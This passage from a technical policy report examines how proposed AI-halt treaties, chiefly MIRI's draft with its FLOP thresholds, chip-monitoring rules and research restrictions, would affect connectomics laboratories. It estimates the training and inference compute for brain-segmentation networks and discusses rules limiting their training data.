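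Above 10²² FLOP, a laboratory may use only techniques on a whitelist that the Coalition Technical Body keeps. The draft does not contain the list, but it defines methods to include architectures, optimisers (the rules for adjusting a network's weights), data preparation and training algorithms. A U-Net that predicts affinities consists mostly of standard parts. The feedback loop of a flood-filling network, the MALIS loss and local shape descriptors are more specialised, and officials writing the list with language models in mind could easily leave them out. An applicant would then have to get each one added before training.

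A harmless purpose does not excuse a breach. Under the treaty, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of Article IV's limits is presumed to have been trying to create superintelligence. That presumption would initially apply even to a neuroscience group that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its hyperparameter search.

The thresholds could also change during a long project. The Coalition Technical Body may revise them, subject to the Executive Council's veto. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agency's Director-General could make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without the Council's approval. The main reason to lower the limits would be better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued despite the halt and the agency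 lowered the limit to match, the limit would drop from 10²² FLOP to about 4 × 10¹⁹ in five years (calculated for this reference). This is a pessimistic case, because the treaty's research restrictions are supposed to prevent such progress, but mapping a mouse brain could easily take longer than five years.

### Who approves the larger runs

MIRI has published more than one version of the approval rules. The one on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, differs from the November 2025 report on several points that matter to an applicant. Its *Article IV* requires a laboratory to submit a report before training starts, with all the training code and an estimate of total FLOP, and to give the treaty's agency supervised access to its data.

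| | Website version | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Whitelist of techniques | None in Article IV | Required |
| Who grants carve-outs | Two thirds of the Executive Council | The Coalition Technical Body, subject to the Executive Council's veto |
| Carve-outs mentioned | Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, other activities deemed safe | Safe, narrow activities such as self-driving cars |

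The 30-day rule in the website version protects applicants less than it seems to, because the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. The applicant's country can only appeal against excessive delay. But the rule still puts the burden on the agency to respond. Under the November report, a laboratory that gets no answer has no permission, and either country's inspectors can block a run by withholding their approval.

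The November report may be easier for the field as a whole than the website version. Under the website version, a carve-out can allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either would suit connectomics well, since one decision could cover many laboratories. But connectomics isn't on the list of examples, so it would have to qualify as one of the "other activities", and two thirds of a political council would have to vote for the carve-out. Under the November report, the Coalition Technical Body could grant the carve-out unless the United States or China vetoed it.

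An early version of the November report required approval for these runs in its main text, but its commentary on Article IV defended "reporting but not approval". Scher and colleagues dropped that sentence in a revision. A shorter conference paper with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), published in July, leaves the treaty articles to the full report, but its main text keeps both thresholds and again requires approval. It also repeats the revised report's sentence that the research restrictions should still allow safe and beneficial narrow models. Anyone who quotes the draft in an application should therefore rely on the revised text, which requires approval.

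### Chips

Article V, which covers hardware, is more likely to affect connectomics laboratories than the training thresholds are. It requires any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility, even if the chips only run trained networks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

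Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building exceeds it. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Several neuroscience groups that each own one server could therefore form a covered cluster without intending to. A consortium that split one brain volume among small clusters at different universities might also form one, even though each cluster could process its blocks independently.

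Laboratories would still own the chips they moved into a monitored facility and could continue using them for permitted work. They would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move them. Later transfers would need 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. If the agency couldn't confirm that chips were being used only for permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off.

Article VII also allows the agency to slow the links between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data centre, to make secret training harder. Such limits would slow a chatbot fairly little, because a conversation involves little data, but segmentation has to read the whole volume. At 25 gigabits per second (a figure borrowed from the cluster definition for illustration), transferring the 2 petabytes of MICrONS images would take about a week, and transferring an exabyte for a whole mouse brain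 would take ten years (both calculated for this reference). A connectomics licence therefore needs to address bandwidth, which applicants could easily overlook if they think only about training.

Laboratories in countries outside the treaty would be worse off. Article VI creates a presumption against selling them AI chips. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although Scher and colleagues mention banning this as a possible further step.

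### Research on better methods

A laboratory can stay below both the FLOP and chip limits and still break the treaty through its research. Article VIII restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This includes training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing it needs. It also includes distributed training, so a consortium that developed ways to train one network across several universities could fall under Article VIII as well as the chip rule.

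Research outside the restricted categories would remain unrestricted. MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the narrow applications that Article VIII would permit. Brain mapping fits under scientific discovery, but a method that improves general AI wouldn't be exempt just because neuroscientists developed it.

Some of the networks described so far are closer than others to what the halts would restrict. Local shape descriptors and PATHFINDER's shape model deal with the shapes of neurons, which are of little obvious use to a language model. NeuroMamba is a harder case because it uses Mamba, an architecture for long sequences that people also use for language. Applying the existing architecture to brain images should be acceptable. A new variant of Mamba that handled any long sequence with much less computing might be restricted, even if its inventors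 tested it only on fly neurons.

Restricted research is either controlled, with the Coalition Technical Body reviewing and monitoring it, or banned. Researchers may ask the agency where the boundary lies, and a laboratory with a new architecture would be wise to do so before starting work. The agency could also send auditors into organisations that used to do AI research, possibly including Google, which segmented the male fly and H01 datasets.

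#### Could the treaty restrict connectomics itself?

The commentary on Article VIII poses a more direct threat to the field. In the revised version, Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict routes to AI other than machine learning if research on them seems likely to lead to superintelligence. They list connectomics and brain-inspired AI as examples. The early version did not mention connectomics.

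They don't explain the choice, but presumably they worry that a good enough wiring diagram would help people build a machine that works like a brain. The sentence restricts nothing yet, and the condition that the research must seem likely to lead to superintelligence is hard to meet. But the agency could later add connectomics to the restricted categories without amending the treaty, unless the Executive Council vetoed the change.

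This concern applies whether or not the segmentation network is narrow. A network that can only trace neurons might be harmless and still help produce a map that is useful to AI designers. Limits on the network's size or training data would not prevent that use. Applicants should therefore also expect questions about who will have access to the map and for what purpose, particularly if their stated goal is whole-brain emulation.

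### Other proposals

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, considered an exception for biology well before the draft treaty. His March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that, with complete freedom to write the law, he might allow a single exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Such a system could not be trained on internet text, or to the point where it began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the issue at all.

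A segmentation network easily meets these conditions, because it learns from microscope images and outputs numbers about voxels. It might not have needed the exception at first, since the moratorium concerned large training runs. But Yudkowsky also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years, so it could eventually have applied to small networks too. Because he was ready to give up the exception, his article gives an applicant rather weak support.

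PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes halting the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model from 2023, until developers can guarantee their safety. The halt would cover those with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. The group states that it does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Segmentation is closely related to image recognition, so it seems clear that PauseAI does not intend to halt it.

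The same proposal would also create an international agency to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters, and to approve deployments. Neither power is limited to general AI. A threshold of 1 billion parameters would exempt the training of every segmentation network described so far, since the largest, which NeuroMamba outperformed, has 115 million. The deployment rule has no stated minimum size. Read literally, it could require a laboratory to get approval before using a new network on a brain, although this is probably loose drafting.

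*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, focuses instead mainly on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A segmentation network traces neurons well but has almost no autonomy or generality, so it is far from the kind of system that worries him. Under his approach, regulators would have to judge what a system can do, which is harder to check than a FLOP count but closer to what people fear.

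#### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal is not a halt in the sense used here, but a future halt could use the same measure.

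To compute perplexity, a tester gives the model a text piece by piece and records the probability p that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For N pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and ½ to the next four words. Its perplexity on them is about 2.8, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

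A segmentation network has no perplexity because it can't assign probabilities to words. An attached program that guessed at random among 100,000 possible pieces of text would have a perplexity of 100,000, nowhere near any plausible limit. One could compute a similar number from the network's predictions about voxels, but it would reflect how predictable the tissue is and would not be comparable to a score on text.

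A perplexity limit would therefore not restrict connectomics, but passing it would prove little about safety. A system that planned cyberattacks without using language would also pass, because it would have no perplexity score either. An applicant shouldn't offer the lack of a score as evidence that a network is narrow, and a regulator that adopted perplexity for language models would need another test for image models.

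### The case against any exceptions

Supporters of a strict halt have good reasons to resist exceptions, even for work that looks harmless. One is that regulators would have to approve a model before it exists. Scher and colleagues use FLOP limits because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new AI will be able to do. An applicant may intend to build a "narrow" model, but the trained model might have other abilities.

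Methods also spread between fields. Researchers designed the original U-Net in 2015 to segment biomedical images, and variants of it later became the core of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A reviewer assessing the original work as a medical tool would have had little reason to expect this. A halt that exempted biology could therefore still let researchers develop new AI methods, and engineers who wanted to continue their careers would have a strong incentive to relabel their work as biology.

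Exceptions also make cheating harder to detect. A running cluster stands out if all other large clusters are idle, but if hundreds have licences, inspectors must work out what each is doing, and the United States and China must trust each other's answers. Each government will also want exceptions for its own industries. Once connectomics has one, researchers in drug discovery and weather forecasting can make equally respectable cases for their own, and negotiators could spend years deciding which exceptions to allow while AI development continued.

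Finally, small risks add up. Suppose a halt grants a thousand licences a year, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster over twenty years is then about 18% (this report's calculation, using invented numbers). If the disaster is human extinction, as MIRI fears, nobody could correct the mistake. Delaying brain maps would be a loss too, but people could still make them later.

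These arguments are strong against a broad exemption for science but much weaker against allowing small segmentation networks, because even a strict halt needs a lower limit. Without one, the halt would ban a laboratory from fitting the toy network with 28 parameters. If the limit is 10²² FLOP for everyone, a neuroscience group that stays below it needs no exemption, so it doesn't have to prove that its work is biology, and nobody gains by relabelling other work as biology. The risk per project should also be far below the invented figure above if the network has a few million parameters and was trained only on microscope images.

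Overly broad rules can also undermine the halt itself. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that overzealous officials could inconvenience the public for little or no benefit, and a halt that has to last for decades needs continued public support. The case against exceptions is stronger for runs above 10²² FLOP, new general-purpose architectures, and large clusters that operators could switch from segmentation to other work. In these cases, it is reasonable to require the laboratory to show why a smaller run or an existing method won't do.

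## How much computing the models need

Training a segmentation network like those described so far takes roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft agreement starts to require approval. Running a finished network over a whole mouse brain takes somewhere between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory is therefore much more likely to run into the draft's limit on unmonitored chips than its limit on training. (Except where a source is named, the sums in this section are calculations for this reference. They use the chip makers' peak speeds unless they state a lower one.)

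### Training

Januszewski and colleagues trained the original flood-filling network on 32 Nvidia K40 chips in 32-bit arithmetic. They did not give the duration, so assume two weeks, or 1.21 × 10⁶ seconds. A K40 can do about 4.3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which gives

32 × 4.3 × 10¹² × 1.21 × 10⁶ = 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is one-sixtieth of the 10²² threshold, or one-thirtieth if inspectors count each 32-bit operation as two, as the draft seems to require. The same 32 chips would need more than two years to reach the threshold. A single H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic could do as many operations in two days as the two-week run used.

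The two-week assumption comes from a smaller project. *UNI-EM* (Urakubo, Bullmann and colleagues, 2019) describes software that lets people with little programming experience train these networks. A test user trained a flood-filling network in about two weeks on one GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card made for gaming. At the card's peak of 1.13 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, that is at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The network scored 0.84 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect. Google's network had scored 0.975, but that result included agglomeration and another clean-up step.

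These totals assume peak speeds, so they are probably much too high. Counting operations directly gives a lower figure for the second project. A flood-filling network with about 470,000 weights, as estimated earlier, applies each weight at 18,513 voxels, so one pass takes 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and training on one example takes about three times that. Urakubo and colleagues report 7 million training steps, which they call epochs. If each step used four examples, as in Google's training, the total is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a tenth of what the card could have done in two weeks at peak speed.

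Other networks needed even less computing. In *Consistent Recurrent Neural Networks for 3D Neuron Segmentation*, Gonda, Wei and Pfister (2021) took 24 hours on one Titan X card to train a network that follows many neurons at once from slice to slice. Urakubo and colleagues also compare two networks that outline mitochondria. One took 77 hours on a K40 and the other took five minutes on a GTX 1070, with nearly the same accuracy.

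| Network | Chips and time | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling, Januszewski and colleagues | 32 K40s, two weeks (assumed) | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Flood-filling, Urakubo and colleagues | one GTX 1080 Ti, about two weeks | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Slice-to-slice network, Gonda and colleagues | one Titan X, 24 hours | 10¹⁸ |
| 3D mitochondria network | one K40, 77 hours | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2D mitochondria network | one GTX 1070, five minutes | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
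| NeuroMamba | one V100, a month (assumed) | 3 × 10²⁰ |

No one seems to have published the total training compute for PATHFINDER, the 2025 system, or for MoGen, a model Google has since added to the training process. MoGen generates synthetic neuron shapes as extra training data, and Google Research reports that it reduced reconstruction errors by 4.4%. An applicant who wants to retrain such a system would therefore have to measure the FLOP of each part.

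*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a single large transformer trained to make proofreading decisions, using 716,485 expert decisions and more than 4.5 million images. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per patch. If the network has 86 million parameters, a common size for image transformers, and divides each image into 196 patches, that comes to about 10¹¹ FLOP per image, and a hundred passes over all the images would take roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A network ten times as large would still need only about a twentieth of the computing at the line. This estimate leaves out any earlier training on ordinary photographs, which could easily take more computing than the connectomics part.

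#### How a laboratory could still reach the threshold

The most likely way to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold is a hyperparameter search, which appears to count as a single run. A search would reach it with sixty networks at 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, or thirty if 32-bit operations count double. It would take about 700 networks like the one Urakubo and colleagues trained.

Using a supercomputer does not by itself bring a laboratory close to 10²² FLOP. *Scaling Distributed Training of Flood-Filling Networks on HPC Infrastructure for Brain Mapping* (2019) describes training on up to 2,048 nodes of Theta, a machine built from Intel processors. Together, the nodes had about the peak speed of eleven H100s (comparing Theta's 32-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed) and would have needed eleven days at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP. The purpose of using so many nodes was to finish training sooner, and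 the trained networks were about as accurate as earlier ones.

The margin also depends on the threshold staying where it is. If the threshold fell to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in five years, as in the previous section's pessimistic case, the 2016 training run would be about four times the threshold.

### Inference on a small block of songbird brain

The most useful published figure for inference is for the zebra finch dataset, a block of about a million cubic micrometres. Gonda and colleagues state that "one inference step" of a flood-filling network on this dataset requires 41.05 exaFLOP (4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and takes 3.15 hours.

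The wording is misleading. A single move of the network's window takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than a two-billionth of 41 exaFLOP, so the larger figure must cover a pass over the whole block. Doing that much computation in 3.15 hours requires 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A fast chip of the time, such as Nvidia's P100, had a peak of about 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the work must have been spread over many chips. A thousand P100s running at a little over a third of full speed would reach the required rate.

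The size of the block supports this reading. It contains roughly 663 billion voxels, or 2.6 billion of the 8 × 8 × 4 cells that the window visits. Visiting each cell once would take 45 exaFLOP. If two or three neurites pass through most cells, the total is closer to 90 to 135 exaFLOP, though the software also skips some tissue, which would reduce the total. This estimate is crude, accurate at best to within about a factor of three.

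Dividing 41 exaFLOP by 663 billion voxels gives about 62 million FLOP per voxel, which can be used to estimate the computing needed for other brains. Inference on this small block takes less computing than the 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP estimated for training. At the same rate per voxel, inference would take about 60 times as much computing as training for the male fly's 160 trillion voxels, and about 370,000 times as much for a mouse brain.

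### Inference on a mouse brain

Sheridan and colleagues estimated in 2022 that flood-filling would take about 226 years to process a complete mouse brain on 1,000 GPUs of the time, or 7.1 × 10¹² GPU-seconds. (GPUs are the chips that run most neural networks.) The songbird figures imply that each GPU performed 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so the total is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each GPU performed a full 10¹³ FLOP per second over the same time, the total would be 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

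Scaling up the songbird figure gives almost the same range. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres has 500,000 times the volume of the songbird block, which gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 180 years on the same thousand GPUs. An exabyte of images, at one byte per voxel, holds 1.5 million times as many voxels as the block, which gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 540 years. The second estimate is higher because an exabyte of mouse brain images would have smaller voxels than the songbird images. The 226-year estimate is closer to the first, so it was probably based on voxels the same size as those in the songbird images.

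These sums show that the published numbers are consistent, but they aren't an independent check. Sheridan and colleagues took their computing figures for flood-filling from *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks*, and the 41 exaFLOP figure probably comes from the same measurements.

#### Methods that are a hundred times cheaper

Sheridan and colleagues calculated that affinity networks, even with local shape descriptors added, need about a hundredth as many FLOP as flood-filling. At that rate, segmenting a mouse brain would take 2 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

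The true gap could be larger or smaller than a hundredfold. The comparison understates the computing flood-filling needs because it leaves out the agglomeration step, which also uses GPUs heavily. It also leaves out the watershed and agglomeration steps of the affinity methods, which run on ordinary processors but still take time. Segmenting large objects at a coarse resolution first can make flood-filling about five times faster. That would cut the gap to about twentyfold, although affinity networks could probably benefit too.

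Besides segmentation, the pipeline in *Petascale neural circuit reconstruction* uses neural networks to align the images, tell axons from dendrites and find synapses. If each of these three tasks took as much computing as the affinity network, the total for a mouse brain would be four times as high.

### Years on 16 H100s

The draft leaves at most 16 H100s unmonitored, and the time they would need depends heavily on numerical precision. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 6.7 × 10¹³ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is 15 times slower.

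Running time also depends on utilisation, the share of the peak speed that a program reaches. For the songbird run, it works out at about 36% on P100s. On the gaming card, Urakubo and colleagues needed an hour to segment 105 million voxels, which implies about 16%. The table uses 30% as a plausible figure for well-tuned software. Utilisation could be lower on H100s, because their fastest circuits are built for large matrix multiplications and these networks have small filters. The FLOP totals use an assumed 62 million FLOPs per voxel for flood-filling and a hundredth of that for the less compute-intensive method.

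| Dataset and method | FLOP | 16-bit, full speed | 16-bit, 30% | 32-bit, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fly, flood-filling | 10²² | 7 days | 24 days | 1 year |
| Male fly, cheaper method | 10²⁰ | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 days |
| MICrONS, flood-filling | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 months | 10 months | 12 years |
| MICrONS, cheaper method | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1 day | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| Mouse brain (1 exabyte), flood-filling | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 124 years | 410 years | 6,100 years |
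| Mouse brain (1 exabyte), cheaper method | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 years | 4 years | 61 years |

With voxels the size of those in the songbird dataset, the mouse figures would be about a third of those in the table. Voxel sizes also differ between the other datasets, and laboratories often segment at a coarser resolution than they image, so the table is accurate only to within a factor of several.

An estimate in dollars gives a rough check. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts figures from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that put alignment and segmentation of a mouse brain at $400 million a year for two years. Flood-filling at 30% utilisation would take about 58 million H100-hours, or around $120 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is about a seventh of the Wellcome total of $800 million, but the Wellcome figure includes alignment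 and probably assumes older chips.

Payne also expects local shape descriptors to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Arlo Sheridan, lead author of the paper that reported the hundredfold gap, works on Payne's team at the non-profit E11 Bio, so Payne's estimate does not independently confirm that gap.

#### What the large projects used

Chip-hours for H01, MICrONS and the fly maps are hard to find. VentureBeat reports that Google ran flood-filling for the female fly brain on "thousands" of TPUs, its own AI chips. Two thousand of the slowest TPUs that Google rented out at the time would equal about 90 H100s, nearly six times the draft's limit.

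Google may have used so many chips only to finish quickly. Sheridan and colleagues estimate that the region of that brain containing neurites and synapses is about 50 trillion voxels. At 62 million FLOP per voxel, one pass takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about eight days on 16 H100s at 30% utilisation. Projects usually make several passes to test settings and combine segmentations, but even ten would take less than three months.

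### What the chip limit would do

A laboratory mapping a fly connectome could stay below the chip limit and lose a few weeks, which matters little in a project that needs decades of human labour.

A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is a borderline case. An affinity network could segment it in days on 16 chips, while flood-filling would take most of a year per pass. The limit would push laboratories towards affinity networks even where flood-filling is more accurate.

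A whole mouse brain would almost certainly have to be processed at a monitored facility. To finish in two years at 30% utilisation, flood-filling would need about 3,300 H100s. The less compute-intensive method would need 33, which is still twice the limit, and the networks for alignment and synapses would add to that. Thomas Macrina's *AI for Whole Brain Circuit Mapping*, which does not assume a halt, calls the mouse a thousandfold scale-up that requires substantial improvements in both accuracy and cost.

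The draft does not cap the number of chips inside a monitored facility, so the speed of a mouse project would depend on how many chips the facility's owner and the inspectors let it use. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, with inspectors physically present until tamper-resistant devices on the chips can replace them. Connectomics should be relatively easy to monitor because nearly all the computing in a mouse project would be inference with a fixed set of weights. A laboratory could train its networks beforehand on its own 16 chips and give the inspectors the finished weights, so it would never need permission to train inside the facility.

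### A network a thousand times larger

Future segmentation networks might be far larger, as happened with language models. A flood-filling network a thousand times larger than the 2016 one would have about 470 million parameters, which is still small for a language model. Training it for the same number of steps would take up to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 17 times the threshold for approval and about a sixth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilisation would need more than a year. Scaling up from the 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP counted for the gaming card instead gives only 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which requires no approval.

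The total would rise much further if the training data grew along with the network, as it usually does for language models. A thousand times more data would put the total between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the draft bans training runs anywhere in that range. People couldn't label that much tissue, but connectomics has petabytes of unlabelled images, and a network could learn from those, for example by predicting hidden parts of them. A training cap would therefore barely affect present networks and their moderately larger successors, but it would rule out a general-purpose model of brain images trained at very large scale.

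The computing needed for inference might deter a laboratory from building such a model before the training rules did. An affinity network that took a thousand times as much computing to run would need eight months on 16 H100s to process the male fly. A mouse brain would take about 4,100 years on the same hardware, or between six and seven years on 10,000 H100s. A laboratory could reduce this by using the large network only where a small network's output is uncertain. If that were 1% of the voxels, a mouse brain would need about 330 H100s for two years. The laboratory could also run the large network on a sample of tissue and train a small network to reproduce its output. Inference would then need only the computing shown in the table, but the laboratory might still need approval to train the large network.

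## Restricting the training data to electron microscopy

A licence could keep a segmentation network narrow by requiring that it be "trained only on electron-microscope images", which would exclude text, code and photographs. Read literally, this would also exclude the labels that show the network where one cell ends and the next begins, and images from two newer methods that map brains with light microscopes. It would still allow electron-microscope images of things other than brains, such as computer chips.

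| Training data | Literal rule | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw electron-microscope images of brains | Allowed | Allow |
| Labels drawn by people | Not allowed | Allow |
| Corrections from proofreading | Not allowed | Allow, without written comments |
| Neuron shapes from earlier reconstructions | Unclear | Allow |
| Synthetic neuron shapes | Not allowed | Allow if the generator learned only from permitted data |
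| Electron-microscope images of other tissues | Allowed | Allow |
| Light-microscope images of preserved tissue | Not allowed | Allow |
| Everyday photographs, including those behind a pretrained network | Not allowed | Exclude by default |

### Images, labels and corrections

Raw images of brain tissue are the easy case. They are useful even without labels because a network can learn by predicting hidden parts of them (self-supervised learning).

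Any workable rule also has to allow human labels, which take up little space because they take so long to make. *mEMbrain* (Pavarino, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides labelled images from four kinds of animal, which took about 180 hours of expert work and total 1.2 gigabytes.

Their software also shows why corrections should count as labels. A user trains a network on a few labelled images, runs it on new ones, corrects the output and adds the result to the training data. For a roundworm dataset, this took roughly half as long as labelling from scratch, so a ban on corrections would about double the work. Proofreading records can contain written comments, but a segmentation network doesn't need them and a licence can exclude them. The remaining data still records human decisions, but only very narrow ones, such as whether two fragments belong together.

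If a network drafts the labels, some of what it learned from its own training data can pass to the next network. In *SomaNet* (Khateri, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a network labels images for another copy to learn from, and one version of the system starts from DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on photographs. A rule that applied only to the final training set would miss those photographs. The risk is small if people have checked the labels, since an outline of a cell carries little information about anything else. Unchecked labels should come only from networks that also satisfy the data rule.

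Images of other tissues are harmless and sometimes useful. *MitoEM 2.0* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents electron-microscope images of pancreas, kidney, immune cells, sperm-producing cells and brain, with labels for more than 8,000 mitochondria. A laboratory that wants to outline mitochondria in neurons could reasonably train on all of these images.

### Neuron shapes and MoGen

PATHFINDER's shape model estimates whether a piece of neuron looks plausible, and it is trained on shapes that software has extracted from earlier reconstructions. Each shape is a cloud of 8,192 points on the surface of a neuron fragment, all within 10 micrometres of a central point. Intact fragments are the plausible examples, and the software makes implausible ones by joining fragments of two different neurons. An inspector can trace every shape back to a place in the original images, so there is little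 reason to exclude these shapes from the training data.

Synthetic shapes are a harder case. Proofread reconstructions are scarce, so Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, built a generative model that produces synthetic ones. They trained it on the shapes of 1,795 mouse cortex axons that people had proofread, and kept another 263 for validation.

MoGen uses a method called flow matching, which turns a random cloud of points into a neuron fragment. During training, the software pairs a random cloud x₀ with a real fragment x₁ and computes an intermediate cloud

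x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

for some t between 0 and 1. The network receives x_t and t and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the distance and direction that each point must travel. For example, a point that starts at 2 on the x axis and belongs at 10 is at 4 when t = 0.25, and the correct prediction is 8. To make a new fragment, the software starts from a fresh random cloud and moves the points in 100 small steps, following the network's predictions.

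The team generated 126 million false mergers and used some of them as implausible examples when training PATHFINDER's shape model. These generated mergers made up 10% of the implausible examples, or 5% of all examples, because the two classes were equally common. The plausible examples were all real. If MoGen makes a mistake in a shape labeled plausible, the classifier learns from a wrong label, but a flawed false merger is usually still implausible, so its label is still correct.

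With the synthetic shapes, PATHFINDER's errors fell 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon. That is one fewer error for every 28 millimetres (calculated for this reference). The evidence for an improvement is decent but limited, because it comes from one volume of tissue and the team ran the full reconstruction with only one trained classifier for each setting.

More synthetic data did not help further. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%, rose from 93.9% with no synthetic shapes to 94.6% with the 10% share. It dropped to 93.7% at a 50% share and to 66.7% when all the examples being replaced were synthetic. A classifier that accepted every shape would get that same 66.7% on a balanced test. The trained classifier had probably learned to tell generated shapes from real ones, and so it accepted real mergers.

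#### Should a licence allow it?

MoGen's data come entirely from microscopy, but its method comes from general generative AI. It uses flow matching, which image generators also use, and its network is modified from a transformer that other researchers designed for 3D point clouds in general. Rieger and colleagues' main change was to give the network the relative positions of each point's 16 nearest neighbours, a familiar technique.

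A data rule should allow generated shapes only if the generator itself learned only from permitted data. MoGen should be allowed, because it learned only from mouse axons and can produce only neuron fragments. Shapes from a commercial text-to-3D program should not be, even if they looked just like axons. Whether MoGen's method is acceptable has to be decided separately, because this rule covers only data.

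The same condition would also cover synthetic electron-microscope images. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) say in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that Google is exploring how to make such images from generated neurons. The images could train the segmentation network itself, whereas MoGen's shapes so far train only the classifier that checks the network's output. Laboratories may not need to train a new generator during a halt, because Rieger and colleagues have published the code and trained models for several species.

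An applicant who does want to retrain MoGen should count its computing carefully. The model has only 10.7 million parameters, but a full training run took about three weeks on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. At peak speed, they would perform 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, just below the MIRI draft agreement's threshold of 10²² FLOP, and two runs would exceed it. The true total is probably far lower. Even if every parameter acted on every point, a run would need only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (Both are calculations for this reference.)

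### Mapping brains with light microscopes

Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 200 to 300 nanometres, so they can't separate tightly packed neurites. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) enlarges the tissue to overcome this limit. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) soaked mouse brain slices in water-absorbing gels that expanded them about 16-fold in each direction, then stained the proteins and imaged the tissue with a standard microscope. The effective resolution was about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth. Imaging a million cubic micrometres of original tissue took 6.5 hours.

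The resulting greyscale images are similar enough to electron-microscope images that the same kinds of network work on both. The team trained a flood-filling network on a block of hippocampus, using labels that people had made by correcting the output of earlier networks. On 99 hand-traced neurites, the first segmentation had 413 splits and no mergers. Agglomeration reduced the splits to 31 and raised the share of correctly traced edges from 80.1% to 92.8%. Tavakoli and colleagues consider this comparable to the best electron-microscope results, but the test neurites came from the same block as the training labels, so accuracy on new tissue could be lower.

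LICONN can also show where specific molecules are. The team used antibodies to mark two proteins found at synapses, then trained networks to predict the proteins' locations from the greyscale image alone, using the antibody measurements instead of human labels. The networks found complete excitatory synapses with an F1 score of 92%. Antibodies also revealed electrical connections between astrocytes, a type of support cell. Electron-microscope datasets usually lack such connections because seeing them takes especially high resolution.

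#### Protein barcodes

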